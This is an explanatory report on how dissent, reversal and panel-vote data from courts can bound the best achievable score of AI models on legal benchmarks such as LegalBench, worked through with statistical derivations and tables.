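# Using judicial disagreement and reversal data to set ceilings on AI legal evaluation

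## What a legal answer key is and why a perfect score may be impossible

Legal benchmarks are sets of legal questions with recorded answers, known as the answer key or ground truth, that companies and researchers use to measure how well AI systems do legal work. A program or a human grader compares a model's answers with the recorded ones, and the share that match is the model's score. Most of the recorded answers came from a judge who ruled on a case or a lawyer who read a text and labeled it. Judges and lawyers often disagree, so another judge or lawyer might have given a different answer. Courts keep good records of such disagreement in dissents, reversals on appeal, conflicts between appeals courts, and differences between judges who hear similar cases. In principle, researchers could use those records to estimate how high a score can go before the remaining mismatches come from mistakes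 in the answer key rather than mistakes by the model.

LegalBench is a set of 162 legal tasks, most of them yes-or-no questions, on which the testing company Vals AI ranks new models. On Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, dated 1 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first of 149 models with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a margin of 0.33 points either way on the top score, so the order of the three means little. Progress has also been slow. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 87.03%, and the best score since then is only about a point and a half higher. On a coding test that Vals AI runs, by contrast, the best score rose from under 20% to over 90% in the six months before June 2026.

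Scores could stall a little below 90% because about a tenth of the recorded answers are wrong or arguable, or because the remaining questions are hard and all the leading models fail on the same ones. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. If 8 in every 100 recorded answers were plain mistakes, a model with flawless legal judgment would score 92%, 3.5 points above Fable 5. If there were no mistakes, the gap would be 11.5 points. Deciding between the explanations requires evidence from outside the leaderboard on how often a second qualified person would have given the recorded answer.

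### Where the recorded answers come from

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) relies heavily on lawyers' labels. Its tasks draw on 36 bodies of text. Some came from datasets other researchers had published, some came from legal scholars' hand coding for earlier studies, and the team wrote others for the benchmark.

Many of these labels leave no room for argument. One question asks whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs Alice's agreement to sell Bob her bike for $50. US states have adopted the Code for sales of goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. A bike is a good, so the Code applies. Another question asks whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other's books, records or premises to check compliance. The clause lets a party enter "the information system" at any time and download and use any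 data it holds. The recorded answer is yes, but a careful lawyer could say no, since the clause never mentions compliance and a right to use someone's data is not obviously a right to audit them.

Guha and colleagues treat every task as having an objectively correct answer and leave out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". Leaving these out should reduce label noise, meaning variation in the recorded answers that does not come from the questions themselves, so that another equally qualified person might have recorded a different answer. But this works only if someone spots the arguable questions in advance, and the audit clause was not screened out.

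There is reason to think the noise is small on tasks of this type. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argue that most tasks that involve sorting or extracting legal information have answers a larger pool of annotators would agree on. They expect disagreement mainly in atypical cases, such as a request for advice that touches several areas of law. They may well be right, but "atypical" could mean one question in a hundred or one in ten, and how to interpret an eleven-point gap depends on which. Only audits in which new experts relabel the same questions can measure the rate. The problem is worse for open-ended work. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, point out that the profession has no accepted measure of what makes a contract "good", and that grading often requires several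 trained annotators to resolve disagreements.

Court rulings are the other kind of answer key. Courts publish many of them, and a ruling binds the parties even when most lawyers think it mistaken. But each one records a single decision by one judge or panel, and nobody reruns the case before a different judge to see whether the result would be the same. Turning a ruling into a label also requires reading and coding it, which introduces errors. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that the official codes for how a case ended are frequently wrong. About a third of the US civil cases they studied ended in settlement, with no ruling on who was right.

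### Forecasting a ruling, reading a ruling and getting the law right

Researchers use answer keys for three tasks that are easy to confuse: predicting what a court will do, identifying the outcome from a written judgment, and giving the legally correct answer.

In forecasting, a model predicts the result of a case from information available before the court decides it. The ruling is the right answer by definition, however bad its reasoning. Lera and colleagues built such a test from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. At each filing, their model estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. They removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything after it. On later cases held out for testing, 61% of the forecasts were correct, against 45% for always guessing settlement, the most common result.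 When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95 to 97% of the time, but only about one filing in twenty got a forecast that confident. Richer information about the facts, the judge and the law firms raised overall accuracy from 58% to 61% but did not improve forecasts for the hardest cases.

Lera and colleagues do not claim that the missing 39% is the share of lawsuits that nobody could predict. Their data cannot separate cases in which the law is unsettled from cases in which the decisive information never reached the record, for instance because the parties kept it private. A stronger model might also score higher using the same filings, so 61% is not a ceiling.

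Reading the outcome from a judgment is much easier than predicting it. The text usually states that a claim "succeeds" or "fails", so an attentive reader should get nearly every case right. A test meant to measure forecasting can end up measuring reading, because researchers can rarely get claim forms and other papers from before the decision. Instead, they give the model text from the judgment itself and ask for the result.

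*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this inflates scores, using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. An expert with the full judgments recorded a win, a loss or some other outcome for 1,128 claims. The models saw only a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the result, but human annotators still found wording that revealed the outcome in about a quarter of the claims. A simple model trained only on 200 telltale phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each type of outcome equally. The best model with the full summaries scored 62, and two legal experts given the same summaries scored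 about 51.

Watson and colleagues warn against taking that as a sign of superior legal reasoning. They also found that the models did not need the phrases, because removing all 200 before training lowered the score only to 61.6. But that result depends on the list of phrases, which is unreliable. A language model compiled it, and when a law professor and a doctoral student each checked 30 entries blind, they agreed on only 73% of them, so some giveaways probably stayed in the text.

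The expert who made the key had the whole judgment, while the two people who scored 51 had only a paragraph. Much of the gap between them came from how much of the judgment they had, so legal skill alone could not have closed it entirely.

LegalBench tests whether models give the legally correct answer, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether an AI system knows the law. For this task, a ruling is only evidence of the correct answer, because judges make mistakes and a higher court may overturn a ruling after a benchmark has copied it into its key. A model that sides with the losing party has predicted the outcome wrongly but may still be right about the law. According to Kapoor and colleagues, how easy a legal AI system is to test depends on whether a clear correct answer exists and whether the system can see the information that matters. Reading a judgment normally meets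 both conditions. A forecast eventually has a definite answer, but the model may lack facts that the judge will hear. A question about the correct law can include every relevant fact and still have no clear answer.

### The courts that make the rulings

Much of the research on judicial disagreement concerns the US federal courts, where a case starts before a single trial judge. Courts generally assign cases at random, so over many cases each judge in a courthouse gets a similar mix. If one judge rules for plaintiffs far more often than a colleague does, the difference must come from the judges.

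The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where three judges normally decide by majority. A judge who votes against the majority's result dissents. If the panel undoes the trial judge's judgment, that is a reversal. Occasionally the court's judges rehear a case together, or en banc. In the very large Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, eleven of them usually do so. Twelve of the thirteen federal courts of appeals each cover a region, or circuit, and one circuit's precedents do not bind the others. When two circuits answer the same legal question differently, there is a circuit split. The right answer to a benchmark question may then depend on whether the events took place in Texas or in California.

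The Supreme Court can end a split, but it chooses almost all of its cases and takes only a small fraction of those that parties bring to it. It favours questions that lower courts have disagreed on, so its cases are an unusually contentious sample of the law.

The standard of review determines how much appeals judges defer to the trial judge. They decide pure questions of law afresh. They overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and discretionary choices, such as many rulings on evidence, only for abuse of discretion. A panel can therefore uphold a ruling that its own members would not have made.

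### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

When two judges disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the law may allow both answers. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, by the legal scholar Joshua Fischman (2014), defines three terms that separate these possibilities. Inconsistency is the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide the same randomly chosen case differently if the parties argued it before both and each judge decided independently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require one particular result. Judicial error is a decision that conflicts with the result the law does require. Defining inconsistency requires no theory of law, because it depends only on what judges do. Defining the other two requires a view about what the law demands, and legal philosophers disagree about that. Ronald Dworkin, for example,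 held that the law always has an answer.

An invented case, loosely modelled on one of Fischman's, shows how the three differ. A statute gives landlords 30 days to return a departing tenant's deposit. A landlord posts the cheque on day 29 and it arrives on day 32. A later section of the statute counts a deposit as returned on the day it is posted, so the law requires a ruling for the landlord. The local court has two judges, and both overlook that section and rule for the tenant. Inconsistency on this case is zero, and both decisions are errors. A third judge then joins the court, reads the section and rules for the landlord. Two of the three pairs of judges now disagree, so inconsistency rises from zero to two thirds, while the error rate falls from 100% to two thirds.

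Suppose instead that the statute does not define "return" and no earlier ruling settles the point. On most views the law is then open, and none of the three judges has made an error. They could still split two to one, so someone who had only the votes could not tell which statute the judges were applying.

A score ceiling is the highest expected score that any system could reach against a particular answer key with the information it receives. In the same small court, under the statute with the definition, suppose a benchmark takes its key from whichever of the three judges draws the deposit case. A judge-blind model, which sees the case but not which judge will decide it, does best by answering "tenant", which matches the key two times in three. A model that also has the judge's name and past rulings could match the key every time. A model that applies the definition correctly and answers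 "landlord" will match it one time in three.

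## How a disagreement rate becomes a maximum score

In the deposit case, the model that answered "tenant" matched the key two times in three because two of the court's three judges would rule for the tenant. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any yes/no question. Suppose a share p of the judges who might hear a case would say yes. The key holds the answer of one of them, picked at random, and the model has no information about which one. Answering yes matches the key with probability p, and answering no matches it with probability 1 − p. The model's highest expected accuracy on that case is therefore the larger of the two, max(p, 1 − p), which it reaches by always giving the more common answer. Switching between the answers can't raise the score. If p is 0.7, a model that always says yes matches the key 70% of the time, while one that says yes on 70% of its attempts and no on the rest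 matches it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The ceiling for a whole benchmark is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over its cases. If the judges all agree on six of ten cases, split 90 to 10 on two, and split 60 to 40 on the other two, the best expected score is 6 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 9 out of 10, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the average size of the minority. Statisticians call it the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any method can reach with the information it has.

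The ceiling therefore depends on what the model sees. Two cases can have summaries that read the same even though, among judges who know the full file, 90% would say yes in one and 30% in the other. A model with the files can answer yes in the first and no in the second, and score 80% on average, the mean of 90% and 70%. A model with only the summaries can't tell the cases apart, so p averages 0.6 for both and the model can't expect to score more than 60%. The ceiling also depends on which judges are in the pool, so a p measured among judges in Texas is little help in setting a ceiling for an answer key made by judges in California.

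### Agreement between two judges

A model can agree with judges more often than judges agree with each other. At p = 0.7, two randomly chosen judges both say yes 49% of the time and both say no 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. A model that always gives the majority view scores 70%. It disagrees with the key only when the judge behind the key departed from the majority, whereas two judges can disagree because either one did. In the ten-case benchmark, two judges agree 86.8% of the time, 3.2 points below the ceiling.

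Treating the agreement rate between annotators as a maximum score is a common mistake. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found it in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides. They also cite an earlier survey that found 20 systems, across six papers, that scored above the agreement rate between human annotators. To show why this happens, they simulated two annotators whose probability of answering yes rose with a single number attached to each item. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of the annotators' labels and compared all three on 100 new items, using F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed yeses against mistaken ones. Over 100 runs, the annotators averaged 0.58 against each other, and the model averaged 0.67 against the annotators.

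Richie and colleagues then varied the set-up by giving the annotators different leanings, making them more or less consistent, hiding from the model a fact that the annotators used, and making the model's answers partly random. The model beat the agreement rate in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its margin grew when the annotators' leanings differed, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. In all eight combinations where it lost, the model lacked the hidden fact, and in seven of them its answers were also partly random. A model that reads a trial transcript is in a similar position to the model without the hidden fact, since the judge also watched the witnesses, so it may score below the agreement rate between judges no matter how well it understands the law.

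A score above the rate at which judges agree with each other doesn't show much, because the model may be giving the conventional answer every time, which no individual judge does.

### What the disagreement rate alone implies

Researchers can rarely determine p for a case from its ruling, but they can sometimes estimate Fischman's inconsistency (D), the rate at which two randomly chosen judges would disagree. D puts bounds on the ceiling but does not determine its exact value.

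If a share m of judges is in the minority in a given case, two judges drawn at random from a large bench disagree on that case with probability 2m(1 − m). Because m is at most 0.5, 1 − m is at least 0.5, so 2m(1 − m) is at least m. Averaged over cases, the disagreement rate D is therefore at least as large as the Bayes error, which is the average of m. The ceiling is then at least 1 − D.

When a share m of judges takes the minority side in a case, two randomly chosen judges disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). This curve rises steeply at first and flattens as m approaches one half, so for a given average minority share, disagreement is highest when every case has the same split. That average is the Bayes error e, so the overall disagreement rate D can be at most 2e(1 − e). Solving for e shows that the ceiling, 1 − e, is at most (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2.

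This second inequality comes from Cover and Hart's study of a rule that gives each new case the answer of the most similar past case. With enough past cases, the most similar one is practically identical to the new one, so its answer amounts to a second judge's opinion on the same facts, and the rule is wrong exactly as often as two judges disagree. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a short proof that the inequality holds for any distribution of cases. Even with unlimited precedents, a lawyer who predicts rulings from the closest one would have an error rate of D, which can be almost double the Bayes error.

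Suppose D is 20%. The ceiling is then between 80% and 88.7%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across cases. It is 80% if the judges are unanimous in 60% of cases and evenly split in the other 40%. Two judges then disagree on half of the split cases, or 20% of all cases, and no model can do better than guess on the split cases. The ceiling is 88.7% if every case divides the judges 88.7 to 11.3. Other distributions fall in between. If half the cases are unanimous and the other half split about 72 to 28, D is still 20% and the ceiling is 86.2%.

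| Two judges disagree in | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 95% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The range is narrow when disagreement is rare and reaches 12.5 points when D is 37.5%. To narrow it, researchers need to know whether disagreement is concentrated in a few close cases or spread thinly over all cases. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can learn some of this from how often each judge rules one way.

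The formulas assume a bench large enough that drawing one judge barely changes the mix of those who remain. This assumption fails on a small court. In the three-judge court of the deposit case, D is two thirds, so 1 − 2D is negative and the upper limit is undefined. Multiplying D by (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of judges, corrects the problem. The corrected D is four ninths, which gives an upper limit of two thirds, the score that the "tenant" model achieves.

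A model's score also puts an upper limit on the disagreement rate D. A model can't expect to score above the ceiling, so a score of s implies that D is at most 2s(1 − s). For Claude Fable 5's 88.56% on LegalBench, that limit is about 20%. The inference would be exact only if every question were yes/no, each label came from one randomly drawn lawyer, and the model had not seen the answers in training. None of these conditions fully holds. Still, anyone who believes that qualified lawyers would disagree on a third of LegalBench's questions has to explain how models score so well on it.

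A ceiling is an expected score, so a model can exceed it by luck on a short test. On 200 cases with p = 0.7, the majority-view model should score 70% on average, but about one time in forty it will score above 76%.

### One judge, a panel or a full court

So far the key has held a single judge's answer. If it holds the majority vote of several judges instead, individual departures partly cancel out and the result is easier to predict. With p = 0.7 and three judges who vote independently, the majority says yes when all three do (34.3% of the time) or when exactly two do (44.1%), so the ceiling is 78.4%. With nine judges it is about 90%.

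| Share of judges who would say yes | Key from one judge | Key from a majority of three | Key from a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57.5% | 62.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

A larger panel does little to make close cases more predictable. When p is 55%, the majority vote of even nine judges is not far from a coin toss, and when p is 50%, adding judges doesn't help at all. A disagreement rate measured among single judges must therefore be converted before it can set a ceiling for an answer key made from panel decisions, and the conversion requires each case's p or some assumption about it.

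The figures also assume that judges vote independently, but judges on a panel read each other's drafts and discuss the case. If two of the three always followed whichever judge wrote the first draft, a majority of three would be no more predictable than a single judge, and the ceiling at p = 0.7 would fall back to 70%. The 90% figure for nine judges fits the US Supreme Court even less well, because the same nine justices hear nearly every case instead of being drawn at random. A model that knew how each justice would vote could predict the result every time, even on a five to four split.

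An answer key can become more predictable without becoming more correct. If the three judges in the deposit case sit together, the two who overlook the definition always outvote the third, so the ceiling is 100%. A model that applies the statute correctly scores zero.

### Sentences, damages and other graded answers

Some keys hold numbers, such as months in prison or dollars in damages, and researchers often score a model by how closely its numbers correlate with the recorded ones. The ceiling on that correlation depends on the key's reliability, the share of the variation in the recorded numbers that comes from real differences between cases rather than from who recorded them.

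A recorded sentence can be modeled as the average that all judges would give in the case, plus a deviation particular to the judge who gave it. Reliability is the share of the variation in sentences that comes from differences between cases. Two judges who sentence the same defendants share the averages but not the deviations, so their sentences correlate at the reliability. A perfect model predicts the averages and adds no deviation of its own, so its correlation with the recorded sentences is higher, at the square root of the reliability. If 80% of the variation in sentences came from the cases, two judges would correlate at 0.80 and the best model at 0.89.

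*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through the calculation on a subject outside law. Participants in 70 sessions looked at street photographs from an English town and rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel there, giving 3,669 ratings of 494 images. The researchers split each image's raters into two random halves, averaged each half's ratings, and correlated the averages across images. They repeated this 2,000 times and got an average correlation of 0.356. Half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, so they corrected for this with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which gives a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling on a model's correlation with the average ratings is the square root of the reliability, about 0.725, though the paper reports 0.737. The researchers' own model reached only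 0.262, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its weakness.

They also estimated that the ceiling would rise from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. An answer key that records one judge's sentence per case is like having one rating per image. Judges presumably agree about sentences more than strangers agree about streets, because the law constrains them. But nobody can apply the split-half method to judges directly, because two judges almost never sentence the same defendant.

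A sentencing model that doubled every sentence in the key would still correlate perfectly with it. Researchers who grade school essays by computer often use quadratic weighted kappa instead of correlation. This agreement measure penalises large differences more than small ones, and also penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) contains a proof that, when the key is the average of two human graders' scores, agreement between the graders generally understates the ceiling on this measure too. The gap between that agreement and the ceiling widens as the graders get noisier.

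*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports an automated grader whose result falls inside that gap. Four people and the grader scored the same 168 images. The grader's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four people's scores, while each person's correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. The comparison slightly favours the grader, because an average of four is a steadier target than an average of three.

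Adding questions to a benchmark does not make up for having only one grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks graded by AI models and reports that, with a single grader, how consistently scores separated one system from another levelled off as questions were added. A grader's preference for one system's style carries over from question to question, so more questions can't average it away. On three of the four benchmarks, two graders with 30 questions separated systems more consistently than one grader could with any number of questions. On the fourth, one grader needed 153 questions to match them. The same arithmetic would apply to a legal benchmark graded by one lawyer.

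### Estimating the ceiling from a few judges per case

The formulas require an estimate of p. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple method for yes/no questions. It takes the share of qualified people who gave the less common answer to each question and averages those shares over all the questions. The average is an estimate of the Bayes error. Whoever calculates it doesn't need to train a model or see the questions, so the method would suit courts with confidential files.

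The most court-like example from Ishida and colleagues is ICLR, a scientific conference where reviewers score each paper and a senior researcher then accepts or rejects it. They converted the reviewers' scores into a probability of acceptance, using the actual decisions to set the scale. The Bayes error ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022, which would put the ceiling on accuracy in predicting decisions between 90.4% and 93.2%. They assume that the senior researcher in effect decides at random, with the odds set by the scores. If that person also reads the paper and notices something the scores miss, some of the apparent randomness has a cause, and a forecaster who also read the papers could beat 93%.

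*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce a badly wrong ceiling. Probabilities are calibrated when, for example, plaintiffs win 70% of the cases in which they were given a 70% chance. If plaintiffs win half their cases in a court, a forecaster who gives every plaintiff a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. The method would then report a ceiling of 50%, even if the outcome of every case were obvious to anyone who read the file.

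A similar problem arises when the people who made the answer key are not the people whose disagreement sets the ceiling. Ishida and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles for which other researchers had collected about 50 new human labels per image. The Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, made fewer errors than the estimated Bayes error, which is meant to be the lowest error rate any model can reach. They suspected that test images had leaked into the training data, so they also tried a version without duplicates and a newly collected set of photographs. The model did worse on both but still scored above the estimated ceiling.

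The labels were the better explanation. The original images were chosen before anyone shrank them, while the 50 later labelers saw only the blurry small versions and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the later labelers, its error matched or slightly exceeded the Bayes error. Like those labelers, the two experts in Watson and colleagues' tribunal study saw only a reduced version of the material, in their case summaries. A model with the full judgments could easily exceed a ceiling based on their disagreement.

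Even with the right people, having only a few per case tends to understate disagreement and so set the ceiling too high. If judges are evenly split on a case and three are chosen at random, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the case looks certain. Otherwise they split two to one, and the minority looks like a third. The apparent minority averages 25%, when the true figure is 50%. With nine judges it averages about 36%. With one judge per case, the minority is always zero and the estimated ceiling is 100%.

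With three judges, the apparent minority share averages p(1 − p), which is exactly half the rate D at which two judges disagree. If D is 20%, the method therefore reports a ceiling of 90%, which is higher than a D of 20% allows. The same error occurs at any level of disagreement. Federal appeals panels normally have three judges, so a researcher who simply averaged their minority votes would report an impossibly high ceiling, even if the judges voted independently. Counting how often pairs of judges disagree avoids this bias and gives a valid, though wider, range.

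Ushio and colleagues proved that, on average, estimates from a few labels per question never overstate the Bayes error, so they never understate the ceiling. Halving their upper bound on the bias takes about twice as many labelers on clear questions and four times as many on evenly split ones. For CIFAR-10, which has 50 labels per image and few ambiguous pictures, the bound is under 0.3 percentage points, compared with 55.7 in the earlier proof. Courts almost never supply 50 independent votes on one case, and the cases that reach a panel are often the contested ones.

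Statisticians can correct part of the bias by using information from other cases. Suppose that in some area of law every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common. Among cases where three judges voted three to nothing, the true minority share then averages about 19% rather than zero, because some contested cases happen to produce unanimous votes. Among cases that split two to one, it averages about 31%. Half of all cases fall into each group, so the Bayes error is 25%, while the simple method gives 16.7%. If judges in that area nearly always agreed, the true minority share in three to nothing cases would average closer to zero. The correction is only as good as the assumption about how contested the cases are, which researchers have to estimate from the same sparse votes.

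Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested how much this matters for recognizing emotions in text, where three labels per item is normal. In simulated data with a true Bayes error of 26.1%, the simple method underestimated it by 7.2 points with three labelers per item and 4.4 with five. A second standard estimator overestimated it by 6.4 and 4.0 points. A correction of the kind just described was off by 0.3 points or less. The test was favourable because the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the correction assumes. Even so, the correction's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three labelers and 89% with five.

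On real data the true Bayes error is unknown, and the conclusion depends on the method used to estimate it. GoEmotions is a collection of online comments, each labeled by an average of 3.4 people. Inoshita sorted the comments into seven broad emotions and tested a widely used classifier, which got 38.8% of them wrong. The simple method gave a Bayes error of 25.8%, so the classifier could improve by 13 points. The method that tends to overestimate gave 39.1%, which leaves no room for improvement.

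Inoshita also tried to remove labelers' careless mistakes from the estimate. Depending on the method and on whether this adjustment was made, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten its ceiling, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that something in the estimate is wrong. The bottom of the range, however, assumes an answer key with careless mistakes removed. Against the existing key, a model loses points because of careless labels as well as honest disagreements. After checking the result under different settings, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

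## Dissent rates as a measure of disagreement

Votes on appeals panels seem ideal for estimating a score ceiling. A trial ruling records only one judge's answer, while an appeal records the answers of three judges who read the same briefs and considered the same question on the same record. Researchers can therefore compare judges without finding similar cases or assuming anything about how a court assigned them. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States that used such votes to test a common assumption in research on judges, that a judge who is stricter than a colleague on average is stricter in every case. The study found that the assumption is false.

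If judges vote independently, a dissent rate is easy to convert to D, the rate at which two judges disagree. Suppose a share p of the judges on a court would vote to uphold a ruling. A panel of three splits two to one, in either direction, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² = 3p(1 − p). Two judges drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so D is two thirds of the rate at which panels split, whatever the mix of easy and hard cases. Counting pairs gives the same ratio, because two of the three pairs of judges on a split panel disagree.

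Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), counted about 13,000 federal appeals opinions with a dissent between 1990 and 2007, or 2.6% of the appeals decided on the merits. D would then be 1.7%, and the ceiling for a key that holds one judge's answer would lie between 98.3% and 99.1%. A benchmark built from appeals would more likely record the panel's result, which puts the ceiling between 98.3% and almost 100%. On these figures, if a model scored 90% on questions taken from appeals, the answer key could account for very few of the answers marked wrong.

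Other evidence makes that hard to believe. *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes* (Copus and Hübert, 2025) uses machine learning to estimate that at least 38% of Ninth Circuit cases could come out differently depending only on which panel heard them. The chance that two random panels would disagree may be much lower, so the figure doesn't convert into a ceiling. But it is difficult to reconcile with a split rate of 2.6%. If judges voted independently and all the splits fell evenly among those 38% of cases, only about 2% of judges would hold the minority view in each case, and a panel would reach the less common result about once in 600 draws, which is too rare to detect from decided cases. More likely, many judges who disagree don't dissent.

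### Why judges who disagree often join the majority

Epstein and colleagues, including Posner, who was then a federal appeals judge, call this dissent aversion. Judges must write the majority opinions they are assigned but never have to write a dissent, so a dissent is extra work. It also makes more work for the majority, whose opinions in the study's sample were about 20% longer when someone dissented. Colleagues may resent that, and the dissenter will need their votes in later cases. The rewards are small. Other judges rarely cite dissents, and although a dissent makes the Supreme Court more likely to take the case, the chance remains tiny.

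If judges sometimes withhold dissents to save effort or stay on good terms with colleagues, the dissent rate should vary with factors unrelated to how clear the law is. Epstein and colleagues found that it does. Circuits with heavier caseloads had fewer dissents, and so did circuits with fewer judges, where any two colleagues sit together more often and have more reason to get along. Circuits whose judges were further apart ideologically had more dissents. Two circuits whose judges privately disagree equally often could therefore have different dissent rates because one is busier.

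Judges also work at reaching agreement. *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals* (Larsen and Devins, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 25 federal appeals judges, including at least one from each circuit. Nearly all of them endorsed the idea that a panel should reason its way to a joint decision. In at least some circuits, after a two-to-one vote, the two judges in the majority ask the third whether a narrower ruling would win their agreement. Sometimes they offer to leave the opinion unpublished, so that it sets no precedent. These compromises hide the divided vote and can also change the question the case decides. If a panel splits on a broad question and then agrees on a narrow one, its unanimous ruling answers only the narrow question. A benchmark that used the case to test the broad question would be relying on an answer the panel avoided giving.

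Judges in the majority can also give way to a colleague in the minority. Several studies have found that panels with judges appointed by presidents of both parties decide politically controversial cases differently from panels with appointees of one party, which researchers call a panel effect. Epstein and colleagues explain it by how strongly each judge feels. Suppose two judges lean mildly towards the employer in a discrimination case and the third feels strongly that the worker should win. The third can credibly threaten a dissent, which would take up the others' time and damage goodwill. If one of them decides that the case isn't worth the trouble, the other may follow, and the record then shows a unanimous vote for a result that two of the three judges first opposed. *What men don't see* (a June 2026 preprint) argues that panel effects may also depend on who prepares the case, since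 some courts assign one judge early on to organize and present the material.

Researchers can rarely observe how appeals judges leaned before they conferred, but they have such evidence for the Supreme Court, where the justices vote in a private conference before anyone drafts an opinion. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms in which at least one justice switched sides between the conference and the published decision in 36.6% of cases. Most switches were towards the majority. Justice Byron White left the majority in 3.3% of the cases where he started in it, and left the minority in 22.5% of the cases where he started there. More than a fifth of his initial disagreements never appeared as dissents, even though justices have comparatively little reason to avoid dissenting.

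Losing some of this disagreement is desirable. If a colleague in the deposit case had pointed out the section that defines "return", the two judges who had overlooked it might have changed their votes. The unanimous decision would then be better evidence of the law than their first reactions. But the published vote looks the same when a judge gives way to keep the peace and has learned nothing about the law.

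### What the dissent rate leaves out

The rate also depends on which decisions a researcher counts. The 2.6% figure covers all appeals that ended on the merits, including some that ended without an opinion because the parties settled or abandoned them. In a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, Epstein and colleagues found dissents in 7.8%, three times that rate. But the twelve regional circuits left 85.9% of their opinions and final orders unpublished in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts statistics.

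Neither rate is right for every purpose. A benchmark that draws on published opinions, as most case law collections make it easy to do, needs the rate for published opinions. But whether an opinion is published depends partly on disagreement, since judges can leave an opinion unpublished to avoid a dissent. Larsen and Devins cite research which found that highly polarized circuits are especially likely to do this. Counting only published opinions raises the dissent rate by removing routine cases, but it also removes some cases in which a judge was persuaded not to dissent.

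These older figures may also be out of date. Larsen and Devins report that separate opinions (dissents and concurrences) are becoming more common in the federal appeals courts. The most recent detailed count covers only the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide. Crouch (2026), in *Federal Circuit Dissent Rates Collapse After Newman’s Removal*, examined almost 5,000 of its precedential opinions. About 19% of those from 2005 to 2022 had a dissent, and the rate was above 25% from 2011 to 2013. In 2023 the court suspended Judge Pauline Newman, who had written more than 300 dissents in two decades. The rate fell to 10% that year, 6% in 2024 and lower in 2025.

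The table converts these rates as if judges voted independently and the key held one judge's answer.

| Decisions counted | Dissent rate | Disagreement rate (D) | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal appeals decided on the merits, 1990–2007 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 98.3% to 99.1% |
| Federal Circuit precedential opinions, 2024 | 6% | 4.0% | 96.0% to 98.0% |
| Sample of published appeals opinions, 1989–1991 | 7.8% | 5.2% | 94.8% to 97.3% |
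| Federal Circuit precedential opinions, 2005–2022 | 19% | 12.7% | 87.3% to 93.2% |

Taken literally, the Federal Circuit figures mean that patent rulings became five to nine points more predictable in about two years. Part of that change could be real, because a court without its most frequent dissenter does agree more. But Crouch found that the dissent rate has fallen by about half even on panels without Newman, and the judges on those panels had little reason to start agreeing about patent law in 2023. Crouch suggests that Newman's departure changed the court's culture of disagreement. If so, much of the fall came from judges voicing their disagreement less often, rather than disagreeing less. A change in the court's mix of cases could also have contributed.

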